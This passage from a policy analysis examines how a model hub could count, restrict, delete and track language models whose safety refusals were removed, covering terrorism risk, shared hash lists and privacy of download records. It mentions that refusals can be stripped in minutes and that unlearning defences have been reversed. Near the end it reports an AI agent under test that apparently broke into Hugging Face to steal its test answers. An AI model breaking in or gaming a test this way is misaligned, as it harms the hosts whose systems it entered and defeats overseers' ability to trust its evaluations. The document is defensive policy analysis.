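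Compressed copies make up most of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey, but they seem to receive a much smaller share of downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* puts their share at 10.1%, and Longpre and colleagues put the share of downloads going to quantized models across all of Hugging Face at 4%. The 10.1% figure is probably too low. The largest redistributor, which specialises in compressed copies, had 21.5% of the downloads by itself, so Sokhansanj's method of recognising compression from labels must have missed many copies. Neither figure includes downloads from Ollama's registry, which supplies mostly compressed models.

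### Circulation that nobody counts

Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread to five other hosting platforms. A count on Hugging Face excludes every download from those sites. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope or the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee, and no outside researcher can search private repositories. People can also share a model in a chat group or on a memory stick.

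Online services are another gap, and the evidence conflicts on how much they matter. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, and concluded that people rarely use such models through the cloud. But Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran uncensored models, some under altered names. In the 10a Labs survey, 110 of the GitHub applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a model without installing anything. A survey of one large marketplace would miss most of these.

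Even a perfect count of copies would not measure how much people use a model. Someone who tries the stripped Plover for ten minutes and deletes it adds one download, as does someone who uses it every day for a year.

None of these studies measured how widely models stripped of their refusals circulate among terrorists. Lin and colleagues came closest to studying offenders. They searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. They also sorted the models on Hugging Face into ten categories by advertised function. Sexual content and role-play were among the largest categories, and terrorism was not one of the ten.

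Download totals can't reveal a rise in the number of would-be attackers. If 10,000 people have downloaded the version of Plover with its refusals removed, and only one of them is a would-be attacker, nine more attackers would raise the total by less than 0.1%. That change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the count.

Better evidence of terrorist use would have to come from criminal investigations. Police could hash the model files on devices they seize from terrorism suspects and compare the results with a hub's index of known stripped models. This would show whether suspects had exact copies, without requiring the hub to reveal who had downloaded the models. A hub would learn more about terrorist use from a few dozen cases than from another count of repositories, although the cases would represent only the people police had caught.

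### Figures a hub could publish

Five figures, published every quarter, would answer most of the questions that outside counts leave open.

| Indicator | How the hub would get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stripped models, new and in total | Group copies with their originals, using hashes and weight comparison | Misses models that nobody has recognised |
| Repositories and accounts that carry them | Count the members of each group | Shows supply, not use |
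| Estimated number of stripped models missed | Test a random sample of the remaining models | Wide margin of error |
| Distinct downloaders, and the share who downloaded one of the ten most popular models | Count accounts and internet addresses once each | Addresses are not people |
| Reports of terrorist use, and how many had documented evidence | Moderation records | Depends on who reports |

Hugging Face already has a way to estimate distinct downloaders. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, the request logs it sells to some publishers include a scrambled version of each user's account identifier or, if the user has not logged in, of their internet address. Counting each scrambled value once would remove most repeated requests from automated tests. The result would still be approximate, because a whole university may share one address, and someone who switches from home internet to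 a phone network may be counted twice. The hub would need to publish only the total.

A hub should publish its estimate of missed models with a range. If reviewers found 6 stripped models in a random sample of 10,000, the best estimate for 2 million models would be 1,200, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 440 to 2,600. A hub that published only the 1,200 might report a large rise or fall the next quarter even if the true number had not changed.

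Download figures also need a comparison with ordinary models. Cumulative downloads of the leading models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. If downloads of stripped models had tripled over that year, they would have halved relative to those of the leading models, although the tripling reported alone would suggest a growing problem. A hub that changed its definition of a stripped model would also have to recalculate earlier quarters to keep the figures comparable.

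The hub should publish totals instead of a ranking that names individual models, since a list of the most popular models with their refusals removed would help people find them. Independent auditors could check the underlying list in private.

Only the last indicator concerns terrorism directly, and it would probably be close to zero most quarters. A count of zero would not prove that terrorists avoid these models, because a hub rarely learns what people do with a download. But if a hub cited terrorism to restrict thousands of models and documented almost no cases, the public could see that it was acting on a predicted risk and ask for the evidence behind the prediction.

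## Enforcing the rule, and what survives a removal

A report about a stripped model usually names one repository, but the same weights may be in a dozen others on the hub. Moderators have to decide what to do about the reported model and how many of its copies the decision should cover. Even a correct decision achieves little if users can download another copy.

### A case from report to closure

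Suppose a user reports a compressed copy of the stripped Plover, says it explained how to attack a crowd, and attaches a screenshot. The hub has adopted the draft rule, so it can delete a model only if the uploader made or shared it to help terrorists. It can gate a modified model that answers requests for mass-casualty help that the base model refuses.

Staff first sort reports by urgency. A report that mentions a planned attack should reach the police within hours. A claim that an uploader belongs to a terrorist group comes next, and a complaint that a model never refuses can wait, because thousands of other models never refuse either. The Plover report falls in between, since it describes help with an attack but no attacker. People who file reports also need a private way to send such evidence. Hugging Face's report button opens a public discussion, but the company's head of communications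 told Transformer that people could email its safety address instead.

Staff should save the evidence before they contact the uploader, who could change the page. They need the model card, the hash of every file, and a copy of the weights that only reviewers can open. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, says in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) that material removed by a platform may be impossible to recover, even if it has value as evidence.

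The screenshot proves little, because it could show any model, including an ordinary one after a jailbreak. Reviewers run the reported request and other requests several times on both the compressed copy and the original Plover, and a weapons specialist judges the answers. In this case, the copy gives accurate help, the original refuses, and nothing suggests that the uploader supports terrorism. The draft rule lets the hub gate the copy but not delete it.

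The hub should start searching for copies before it notifies anyone, so that it can restrict them all at once. Staff use hashes and weight comparisons to find the producer's full-size version and copies from two other redistributors. Every version that contains the edit needs the same gate.

The draft rule depends on the uploader's intent, so it can miss copies of a deleted model. If an Islamic State supporter builds a model for recruitment and a redistributor's software automatically compresses and reposts it, the rule, read literally, would delete the original but keep the copy, because the redistributor had no terrorist purpose. The rule needs a further clause covering copies of any model that the hub has deleted because of its terrorist purpose.

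The notice should tell each uploader which files the hub has restricted, under which clause, on what evidence, and what would lift the restriction. It should describe the test results without reproducing the answers, or the notice would contain attack instructions. After Hugging Face removed a model without explanation in October 2026, other producers could not tell whether the model's name, its abilities or a complaint had prompted the removal.

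Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear any appeal. A redistributor might show that the file came from the original Plover, or offer a version that refuses requests about mass-casualty weapons. The producer should also be able to appeal, because a finding about one copy also applies to the edit it contains. The hub therefore has to record which restrictions depend on which finding. Otherwise a successful appeal would lift the restrictions on one repository and leave several others wrongly restricted.

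The final record should also list the account's other models, even if the hub takes no action on them. In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. The company removed some, left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them in bulk. A brief search found many more such models from the same accounts. Hugging Face appears to have reviewed each listed model separately, without checking what else its account had uploaded.

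### What each measure stops

A warning label does not change who can access a model. It helps users who might accidentally choose a model without safety refusals, such as a small firm looking for a customer-service chatbot, but it also helps people who want such a model find one.

Removing a model from search and rankings affects people who browse, but not people who have a link or use software that requests the repository by name. Hiding a model this way may work best in its first days. 10a Labs found that one of the largest redistributors chose models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and labels. If that redistributor relied on the hub's search, hiding a new model might have kept it from publishing a compressed version that most people can run.

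The effect of gating depends on who approves the requests. On Hugging Face that is normally the uploader, and a producer who objects to restrictions can approve everyone. If the hub's staff spent five minutes on each of 10,000 requests for the stripped Plover, they would need about 830 hours, or half a working year for one person. A hub could review requests this way for a few dangerous models but not for thousands.

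Deleting a model's page stops everyone from downloading it there, including researchers who need the exact file to repeat an experiment. Suspending an account also stops its future uploads, at least until the owner opens another account. But most producers in the 10a Labs survey had published only one stripped model, so most suspensions would prevent few new ones. For accounts that upload often, a milder measure is to hold new uploads for review.

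Detecting re-uploads by file hash takes little compute but misses newly compressed versions. Catching those requires comparing weights, which takes more. With either method, the hub should send a match to a reviewer instead of rejecting it automatically, because a second uploader may have a different purpose.

| Measure | Whom it stops | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | People who would choose the model by mistake | All access | Advertises the lack of refusals |
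| Removal from search and rankings | People browsing the hub | Direct links and outside search engines | Harder for researchers to find models |
| Gating | People who won't log in, wait or explain themselves | Anyone who lies convincingly, and ungated copies | Staff time and users' anonymity |
| Deletion | Everyone who uses that page | Copies on other accounts, sites and computers | Lawful users lose the file |
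| Account suspension | The account's future uploads | Copies by others, and new accounts | Removes the account's unrelated models |
| Blocking re-uploads | People who upload the same file again | Altered files, unless the hub compares weights | Reviewing matches |

A hub can also require applications that run on its own servers to filter requests and answers. Hugging Face has made little use of this power over image tools. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, gave the site's nine most popular image-editing tools a photograph of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven complied. Only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation. Filtering these applications would leave the downloadable weights untouched, so it would burden researchers much less than deleting the weights.

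### How much a takedown removes

In the 10a Labs survey, one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 compressed copies on other accounts. If Hugging Face deleted only the originals, it would remove 1.6% of the 12,360 repositories in the survey and leave nearly all of the producer's work available. If it also traced and deleted the copies, it would remove about 16%.

Redistributors are a more concentrated target. The three largest had published 4,205 compressed copies in total (2,905, 936 and 364). Suspending all three accounts would remove 34% of the repositories, including just over half of the compressed copies.

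Suspending the third account would remove at least 25,600 unrelated models, because only 364 of its more than 26,000 models are stripped. If the hub spared that account, it would remove 3,841 stripped repositories instead of 4,205, or 31% of the total instead of 34%. It could also delete only the 364 stripped models and keep the rest. The largest account may well hold many ordinary models too, so the hub should count them before suspending it.

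| Action | Survey repositories removed | Share of 12,360 | What stays on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one producer's originals | 192 | 1.6% | About 1,800 copies by others |
| Delete those originals and their copies | About 1,990 | 16% | Other producers' models |
| Suspend the two largest redistributors | 3,841 | 31% | Originals and 4,323 compressed copies |
| Suspend the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 34% | Originals and 3,959 compressed copies |

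The percentages can't be added together, because the large redistributors probably made some of the 1,800 copies. The percentages are also based on the number of repositories, and a few repositories receive most of the downloads.

Takedowns are least effective against popular models, because people make more copies of them. If the three suspended accounts had made a random half of all compressed copies, a model with two copies would lose both about one time in four, while a model with nine would lose them all about one time in 500. Real copies aren't spread at random, because one account may publish several of the same model, but a model that many accounts have repackaged will still tend to survive. Anyone can also make a new compressed copy while the original is online.

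New uploads would replace the 4,205 lost repositories in four or five months at the early 2026 rate of 879 to 1,077 models a month in this category. Some of those uploads came from the three accounts, so suspending those accounts might slow uploads until others took over the work.

A real-world test of this may already exist. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not establish whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. It concludes that the account's 936 repositories persist as copies elsewhere, but does not report how many have surviving equivalents. Hugging Face could check how many of the original models still have a compressed version on the site and how many gained a new one after the account disappeared.

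### What Civitai's ban did

The best-documented case of displacement involves image models. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 and gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media found that the group had hundreds of members by July and a program for copying models to Hugging Face in batches.

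Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models, according to researchers at the University of Zurich. 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of them, about one in ten, to Hugging Face. The true share may be higher, because the reporter found the copies through the archive's index and would have missed any it did not list. Civitai's ban moved thousands of models to Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that most of the deleted models reappeared.

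The archive also made the surviving models harder to find. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not bring them up, so a user had to know about the separate index. That probably put off some casual users, though nobody counted how many.

Replacing a lost image model of a particular person requires collecting pictures and training it again, whereas a stripped language model can be remade from the base model with a tool that takes minutes. It can therefore return even if nobody saved it, and a hash check could miss the new file because it need not match the old one. However, the image models were mostly small add-on files, which are cheap to archive by the thousand. A stripped language model of several hundred gigabytes costs far more to store and remake, so deleting it could have a longer-lasting effect.

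The effect of a ban also depends on where users can go. Civitai's users moved to a larger hub whose rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people. If Hugging Face banned stripped models, the people who use them would have to move to smaller sites, although about a third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified were already on other platforms.

Defenders of removal reply that inconvenience still deters people who act on impulse. Alan Woodward drew a distinction for Stokel-Walker between criminals stripping models themselves and a hub offering stripped models to everyone. This supports the defenders' argument, but it is expert opinion rather than measurement. The argument is plausible for someone who searches once and gives up, but it is weaker for terrorism than for most misuse, because a person who gives up on a stripped model can try lying to an ordinary chatbot, which already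 works much of the time.

To measure the effect on downloads, Hugging Face could hide a random half of a group of similar stripped models from search for three months, then compare the two halves, counting downloads of every copy. If downloads of a hidden model fell from 10,000 to 4,000 while downloads of its copies rose by 2,500, the real reduction would be 35%, not the 60% drop in the model's own downloads. The experiment would show whether the inconvenience deters anyone, though not whether any of the people deterred were dangerous.

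Civitai's experience is also relevant to when a hub should give notice. In an individual case, a hub can suspend downloads when it notifies the uploader and restore them if an appeal succeeds. A general rule is harder to time, because producers deserve a chance to comment on it and comply, and any period long enough for that also gives people time to copy the models.

### Sharing decisions with other platforms

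A hub's decision has more effect if other platforms learn of it. Informing Ollama may matter more than informing a second hub, because so many applications that use stripped models rely on Ollama's registry. The obvious example to follow for cooperation is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Four technology companies founded the non-profit in 2017, and it had 39 members by the end of 2025.

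GIFCT runs a database of hashes of terrorist material. A member that finds such material on its service adds the hash, and other members check new uploads against the database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains that each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic. This approach would suit model hubs, because one hub might delete a stripped model that another would only gate.

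The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, covering some 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. That is about six hashes per item. A list of models would also need many entries for each edit, since every compressed version has its own hash. If three redistributors each offered eight versions of the stripped Plover, the list would need 24 entries, plus at least one for the original.

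A model built to recruit for Islamic State would fit GIFCT's category for recruitment and instruction, which accounts for only 6% of the hashes labelled by behaviour. About three-quarters of those hashes concern the glorification of terrorist acts. A general model without refusals fits neither category, and listing it as terrorist material would commit every participating platform to a claim that the hub that listed it had not proved.

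GitHub and Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, the year that X, a founding member, left. Members must accept user reports and appeals and publish regular transparency reports. GIFCT lists GitHub's owner, Microsoft, among the companies that use the database or connect to it, but not GitHub or Hugging Face. Hubs could begin by checking the images, videos and documents in their repositories against the database, which already covers such material. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a separate list, built from an archive of 53,990 files that it had verified. It cautions that context often determines whether such material breaks a platform's rules, so a university's research dataset could match the list and still be legitimate.

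GIFCT's critics have long complained that outsiders can't tell how well the system works. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* objected that GIFCT had not disclosed how much content platforms had removed using its hashes, either when it had 40,000 hashes or when it had 200,000. In a letter that the US digital rights group CDT (2020) published, civil society organisations warned that the database was growing in use and scope without enough transparency. They also feared that government members of GIFCT's advisory committee could bring about censorship without legal authority.

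GIFCT has since worked with START, a terrorism research centre, on ways to improve the database. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out the resulting recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. By the end of that year, members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of the feedback agreed with the original entry, which suggests that those entries are mostly accurate, but it is weak evidence about the rest because members did not choose at random which hashes to review.

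A shared list also spreads errors, because every hub that trusts it may restrict a model that one hub wrongly listed. Small hubs are the least able to check. The Global Network Initiative recommends human review of high-risk entries, independent oversight, and a way for users to challenge a decision and correct the database itself. It also warns that inconsistent definitions of terrorism can let a database expand beyond its purpose. But at least one participant in its discussion thought that refusing to use shared databases probably posed even larger risks to human rights.

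A shared list of stripped models could help people find them, a risk that a list of videos largely avoids. Civitai's archivists let people look up a deleted model by its hash and find a working copy, and anyone who obtained a hub's list could build the same kind of directory. Hubs should therefore answer queries about individual files instead of handing out the whole list, in line with the Initiative's suggestion that operators prevent bulk downloads. Each entry should also state why the first hub acted, so that other hubs can distinguish a model made for a terrorist group from one that lacks refusals.

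### Companies that run stripped models

Some people use stripped models through a company's servers. One service in the 10a Labs survey offered 144 models, including mainstream ones, and charged separately for uncensored ones. It had also paid the creator of a popular family of stripped models to make one for it. Others republished that model 73 times on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub repositories used either the model or the company's service. Deleting the model from the hub would not have interrupted the service.

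Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that run models for others to carry out proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. A company could ask who the customer is, what the application does and whether it filters requests about attacks. It could also cut off a customer who ignored known misuse. Limiting the checks to use at scale would spare a student who rents a machine for an afternoon.

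These checks would work best on the largest models, which few people can run at home. They would miss many smaller models. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Customers could also move to a company in a country that requires no checks.

### Testing before release

Hadley also asks any developer of a leading model to try removing the model's refusals before publishing its weights, and to report the result. If removal is easy and the model is highly capable, he argues, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He knows of no major open-weight release that included such a test, although he thinks a competent team could run one in a few weeks.

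The test would help hubs if developers reported how far their models' answers changed, because moderators would then have a baseline for judging derivatives and know which ones to examine first. But Hadley himself thinks refusals can probably be removed from every open-weight model. If so, nearly all models would fail the test, and the decision to publish would depend on how dangerous a model's knowledge was, which developers can assess without removing its refusals.

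Defences against stripping are still weak. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge in a way that resists later modification. Other researchers reversed several of these defences by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. A developer could report that its model resisted today's tools, and someone could still strip it a month after release.

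Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, but Bengio and colleagues caution that it is hard to find every harmful document in such large datasets. Filtering also seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It could therefore make a model without refusals less useful to someone building a chemical weapon but leave it almost as capable of writing propaganda.

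## Download records and the privacy of users

Restricting a model does not stop people who already have it from using it. A hub could search its download records for those who are dangerous, and police may ask for the records after an attack. How much the hub can learn about a person depends on whether it monitors public repository data, aggregate download counts, or records of who downloaded what.

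### What Hugging Face collects and who sees it

Public repository data is mostly about uploaders. Anyone can read a repository's model card, discussions and change history, and see the account names of the people who made them. Moderators could use this data to trace the stripped Plover from its producer to its redistributors without learning who downloaded it.

Hugging Face counts each model's total downloads over the past 30 days and for all time. It counts them on its own servers as it delivers the files, so users' computers send no extra information. Organisations on paid plans can also get daily figures for each of their repositories. Their administrators can see how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not from which repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*. An employer could see that someone's total had grown by 16 gigabytes, but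 not that the files were a model with its safety refusals removed.

Individual records are much more detailed. Hugging Face's privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*, lets it record each visitor's IP address, device, browser, login information, and the date and location of the session. ConductAtlas reads the clause as covering people who aren't logged in. Hugging Face also sells some publishers request logs, which give the time of each request, the repository, the downloader's country and city or region, and the software used.

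The logs identify users only by a hash of their internet address. To count unique downloaders, a publisher needs the same address to produce the same hash every time, but this also lets the publisher follow one person across all of its models. IPv4, the older and still common type of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the hashing does not use a secret key, someone who knew the method could hash every address and look for matches. Hugging Face describes its hashes as non-reversible but does not explain how it makes them.

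| Data | What it contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository data | Files, model cards, discussions, changes, uploaders' account names | Anyone |
| Aggregate download counts | File requests for each model | Anyone, with daily figures for some publishers |
| Individual download records | Internet address or account, time, place, device, repository | Hugging Face, and some publishers in hashed form |
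| Requests for gated models | Name, username, email address, time, answers to the uploader's questions | Hugging Face and the uploader |

### Gating gives the uploader a list of names

Gating produces the most revealing of these records and gives them to the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the uploader can download a file listing everyone who has asked for access, with each person's name, email address and time of request. The uploader can also ask applicants for their employer, country and planned use of the model.

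Giving uploaders the email addresses of people who request access is reasonable when a research laboratory wants to know who is testing its work. But the uploader of a stripped model may be the person under suspicion. If an Islamic State supporter gated a model built for recruitment, every applicant would give that supporter their email address. Some applicants would be journalists and counter-terrorism researchers, who could face threats. Others might be potential recruits, whom the supporter could then contact. Deleting the repository wouldn't delete the supporter's copy of the list.

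The same problem affects measures milder than deletion. If the hub told the producer of the stripped Plover to gate it, thriller writers would have to identify themselves to a stranger who might be using a false name. A hub that requires gating for safety should therefore run the gate itself and show the uploader only the number of applicants.

Applicants whom an uploader rejects can lose privacy too. Hugging Face doesn't let them apply again, and the uploader doesn't have to give a reason. One robotics researcher who was refused access to one of Meta's models posted an appeal, *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, on the model's public page. It included the researcher's university affiliation and the purpose of the research. If someone posted a similar appeal for a stripped model, anyone, including the applicant's employer and government, could see that the applicant wanted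 it.

### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Hugging Face because it serves people in the EU. The regulation treats an IP address as personal data if the company can reasonably link it to a person, and requires a legal basis for recording it. Hugging Face's policy treats use of the site as consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Privacy Policy*. This is a weak legal basis because the GDPR requires consent to be specific, freely given and expressed through a clear action.

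The other likely basis is legitimate interests. A company can rely on it if it has a genuine interest and needs the data to pursue it, and if that interest outweighs the effect on users. Keeping logs for a short time to detect attacks on the servers should pass this test easily. Examining every downloader for signs of terrorism would be much harder to justify, since nearly all of them are innocent. The GDPR also requires a company to tell users which interests it is pursuing. Hugging Face's list, quoted in ConductAtlas' *GDPR Legal Basis Disclosure*, ends with "any other interest reasonably held as legitimate", which gives users very little information.

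Under the GDPR's separate rule on purpose limitation, a hub that collected records to count downloads can't freely reuse them to build a list of suspects. It would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one, get consent, or rely on a law that authorised the change. The regulation also places special limits on private companies that process data about criminal offences, and these might apply to a list of suspected terrorists.

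The sale to Nvidia makes purpose limitation more pressing. Hugging Face's policy allows it to share personal information with companies in the same corporate group, including a group it joins through an acquisition. Nvidia could therefore seek records of who downloads its competitors' models. The GDPR would still require a legal basis and a compatible purpose, even though the policy permits the sharing.

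A company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose of the data requires, and it must tell users how long that is or how it decides. ConductAtlas found that Hugging Face's policy gives no retention period for session, address or device data. Hugging Face does set limits elsewhere, keeping the data behind members' download volumes for 90 days. Its *Security & Compliance* sets a 30-day limit for debugging logs on a service that passes users' requests to companies running models.

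Police in the EU can compel a hub to hand over records. Under rules that took effect in August 2026, authorities in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider based in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. To get detailed records of a person's activity, authorities need a judge's approval and must be investigating a sufficiently serious offence, such as terrorism. An order from a country outside the EU does not by itself justify transferring records unless an international agreement supports it.

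A hub can also approach the police itself. According to the GDPR's preamble, a company may report a possible crime and pass on the relevant data in an individual case. The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to report any information it learns of that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A public comment describing a planned attack would meet that standard, but a download of the stripped Plover would not. Neither law gives a hub a reason to send police a list of everyone who downloaded the model.

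The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so a company usually doesn't need a legal basis to log an IP address. California's privacy law counts IP addresses as personal information, as ConductAtlas notes, and lets residents ask to see or delete their data. But federal law is in one respect stricter than the GDPR about disclosure to the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which probably covers a hub's storage and messaging, forbids providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government except in listed cases, such as an emergency in which the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

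American police can demand a customer's name, connection times and network address with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. They generally need a court order for a fuller log, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. ConductAtlas' *Government and Legal Disclosure* warns that Hugging Face could give the authorities a user's data without the user's knowledge, although this is a summary of Hugging Face's policy rather than its wording.

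### Why a download is weak evidence of intent

Suppose 500,000 people have downloaded stripped models and 10 of them are planning violence. The hub screens all of them for suspicious patterns, and the screen catches 8 of the 10 while flagging 1% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented, and a real screen would probably do worse.)

The hub also wrongly flags one percent of the other 499,990 people, or about 5,000. Of the 5,008 people flagged, only 8, or one in 626, are planning violence. If police spent ten hours on each person, they would need about 50,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 30 investigators, and would still miss two of the ten people planning violence. The same problem arises when searching for rare stripped models among millions of ordinary ones, but here a false flag may send police to an innocent person's home.

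Improving the screen would help only if it became extremely accurate. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 62,500. Developing such a screen would require more confirmed cases of attackers using stripped models than anyone has. The download records also offer little to distinguish attackers from other users, since an attacker and a novelist in the same city can produce identical entries.

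Download records are a poor way to begin an investigation, but they are more useful when police already have grounds for suspicion. Suppose other evidence has led police to 1,000 people, 50 of whom are planning violence. With the same accuracy, the screen would flag 40 of the 50 and about 10 of the others, so four in five flags would be right. But people under investigation may have unusual interests without planning anything. If the screen flagged 20% of the innocent suspects instead of 1%, only about one in six flags would be right.

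### Identity checks for the most capable models

A hub could check the identity of people who download the few stripped models that give the most dangerous help. This would deter some people who want to remain anonymous, help police after an attack, and let the hub ban a person instead of one of their accounts. The check would be less of a burden for people who run very large models, because most of them have to rent servers and have usually given the server company their payment details already.

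Identity checks on people who download models have a precedent in the sale of chemicals. EU law requires sellers of certain explosive ingredients to check a private buyer's identity and licence, and to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. But a buyer who wants to supply ten other people with a chemical needs ten times as much, which a seller might notice, whereas one person who passes a hub's identity check can download a model once and share it with any number of others.

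Hugging Face's gates don't currently perform this kind of check. They pass on the name on the user's profile and an email address, and anyone can invent a name or open a new email account. A serious check would require an identity document, and even then someone could use a friend's.

Such checks would probably discourage some legitimate research. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Wikipedia's readers did not have to identify themselves, so a hub that asked for a passport might have a larger effect. Independent researchers would have the most to lose, because they have no university or company to vouch for them if police ask why they wanted the model.

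Download records are dangerous for users under repressive governments. Russia lists Meta as a terrorist and extremist organisation, so it could demand the names of Russians who had downloaded Llama and call this a counter-terrorism request. Hugging Face could refuse, but this might be harder if it had staff or business in the country making the demand. If it did not record who downloaded models, it could not be forced to hand over their names.

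Download records could also leak. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, it said the intruder had reached internal datasets and service credentials, but the company had not finished checking whether customers were affected. Its later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more reassuring. According to the passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests, and the only customer records it read were "operational metadata tied to search queries" on the dataset server.

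Hugging Face found no exposure of download histories or lists of applicants for gated models. This is only limited reassurance, because the intruder wasn't looking for those records. It was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal the answers to its test. Someone who wanted to identify the users of models with their refusals removed would look for those records.

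Hugging Face had also reported an earlier breach to data protection authorities. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* says the company suspected that someone had accessed secrets, such as access tokens, that developers had stored for their applications. A future breach would be much worse if the hub also stored identity documents, because people can replace a token in minutes but not their name and date of birth.

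The hub could limit this risk by having an outside company check each document and report only whether the person passed. If the company then deleted its records, a breach would reveal little, but police could no longer trace a download to a person. If it kept them, the risk would move from the hub to the company.

People who want to avoid an identity check can often find the same model on another site, so those who identify themselves would disproportionately be people who intend no harm. Copies on other sites are less of a problem for the largest models, which are expensive to host. The case for identity checks is therefore strongest for a very large model that gives accurate help with mass-casualty attacks and has no copies elsewhere. For the thousands of smaller models, the hub would collect a great deal of personal data and stop very few people.

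### Less intrusive designs

Several designs would let a hub measure downloads or assist an investigation without keeping a permanent record of everyone's choices.

| Design | What it still allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate reporting | Measuring how widely models circulate | Can't identify an attacker |
| Short retention | Detecting attacks on the hub and investigating recent events | Older records are gone |
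| Targeted preservation orders | Keeping evidence about named suspects | Police have to act before the hub deletes it |
| Independent audit | Checking how the hub uses and shares records | Finds abuses only after they happen |

PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code, already practices aggregate reporting. Its operator publishes a dataset for which it collects no personal information, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Privacy Notice*. A model hub could go further and count distinct downloaders by hashing each address with a secret key that it destroyed at the end of the month. It could then publish the month's total without being able to link January's downloaders to February's. It would also have to withhold very small figures, because if a table showed one download of the stripped Plover in a small country, a government that monitored internet traffic there might be able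 to identify the downloader.

Deleting download records quickly limits what a breach or a sweeping police demand can reveal. If the 500,000 invented downloaders had arrived evenly over a year, a hub that deleted its records after 30 days would hold about 41,000 of them at any time, or 8%. But if police arrested someone in December who had downloaded a model in March, the hub would no longer have the record. Investigators could still look for the file on the suspect's computer, where they would also find evidence of what the suspect had asked the model.

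A preservation order is an exception to the deletion schedule. In the United States, police can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek legal authority to read them. The new EU rules allow 60 days, which can be extended by 30. To stay targeted, the order has to name an account or an address. An order covering everyone who had downloaded the stripped Plover would preserve the records of thousands of people because of one suspect, and the hub should challenge it.

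Users can't see whether a hub follows any of these rules, so an independent auditor should check. The auditor could test whether old records have been deleted, read a sample of disclosures to police, and look for cases in which the hub reported someone only because of a download. After the sale, the auditor could check whether Nvidia had received download records and what it had used them for. The hub could publish how many requests for records it received, refused and answered, without naming anyone. Some court orders forbid a company to reveal that they exist, so these totals might be incomplete.
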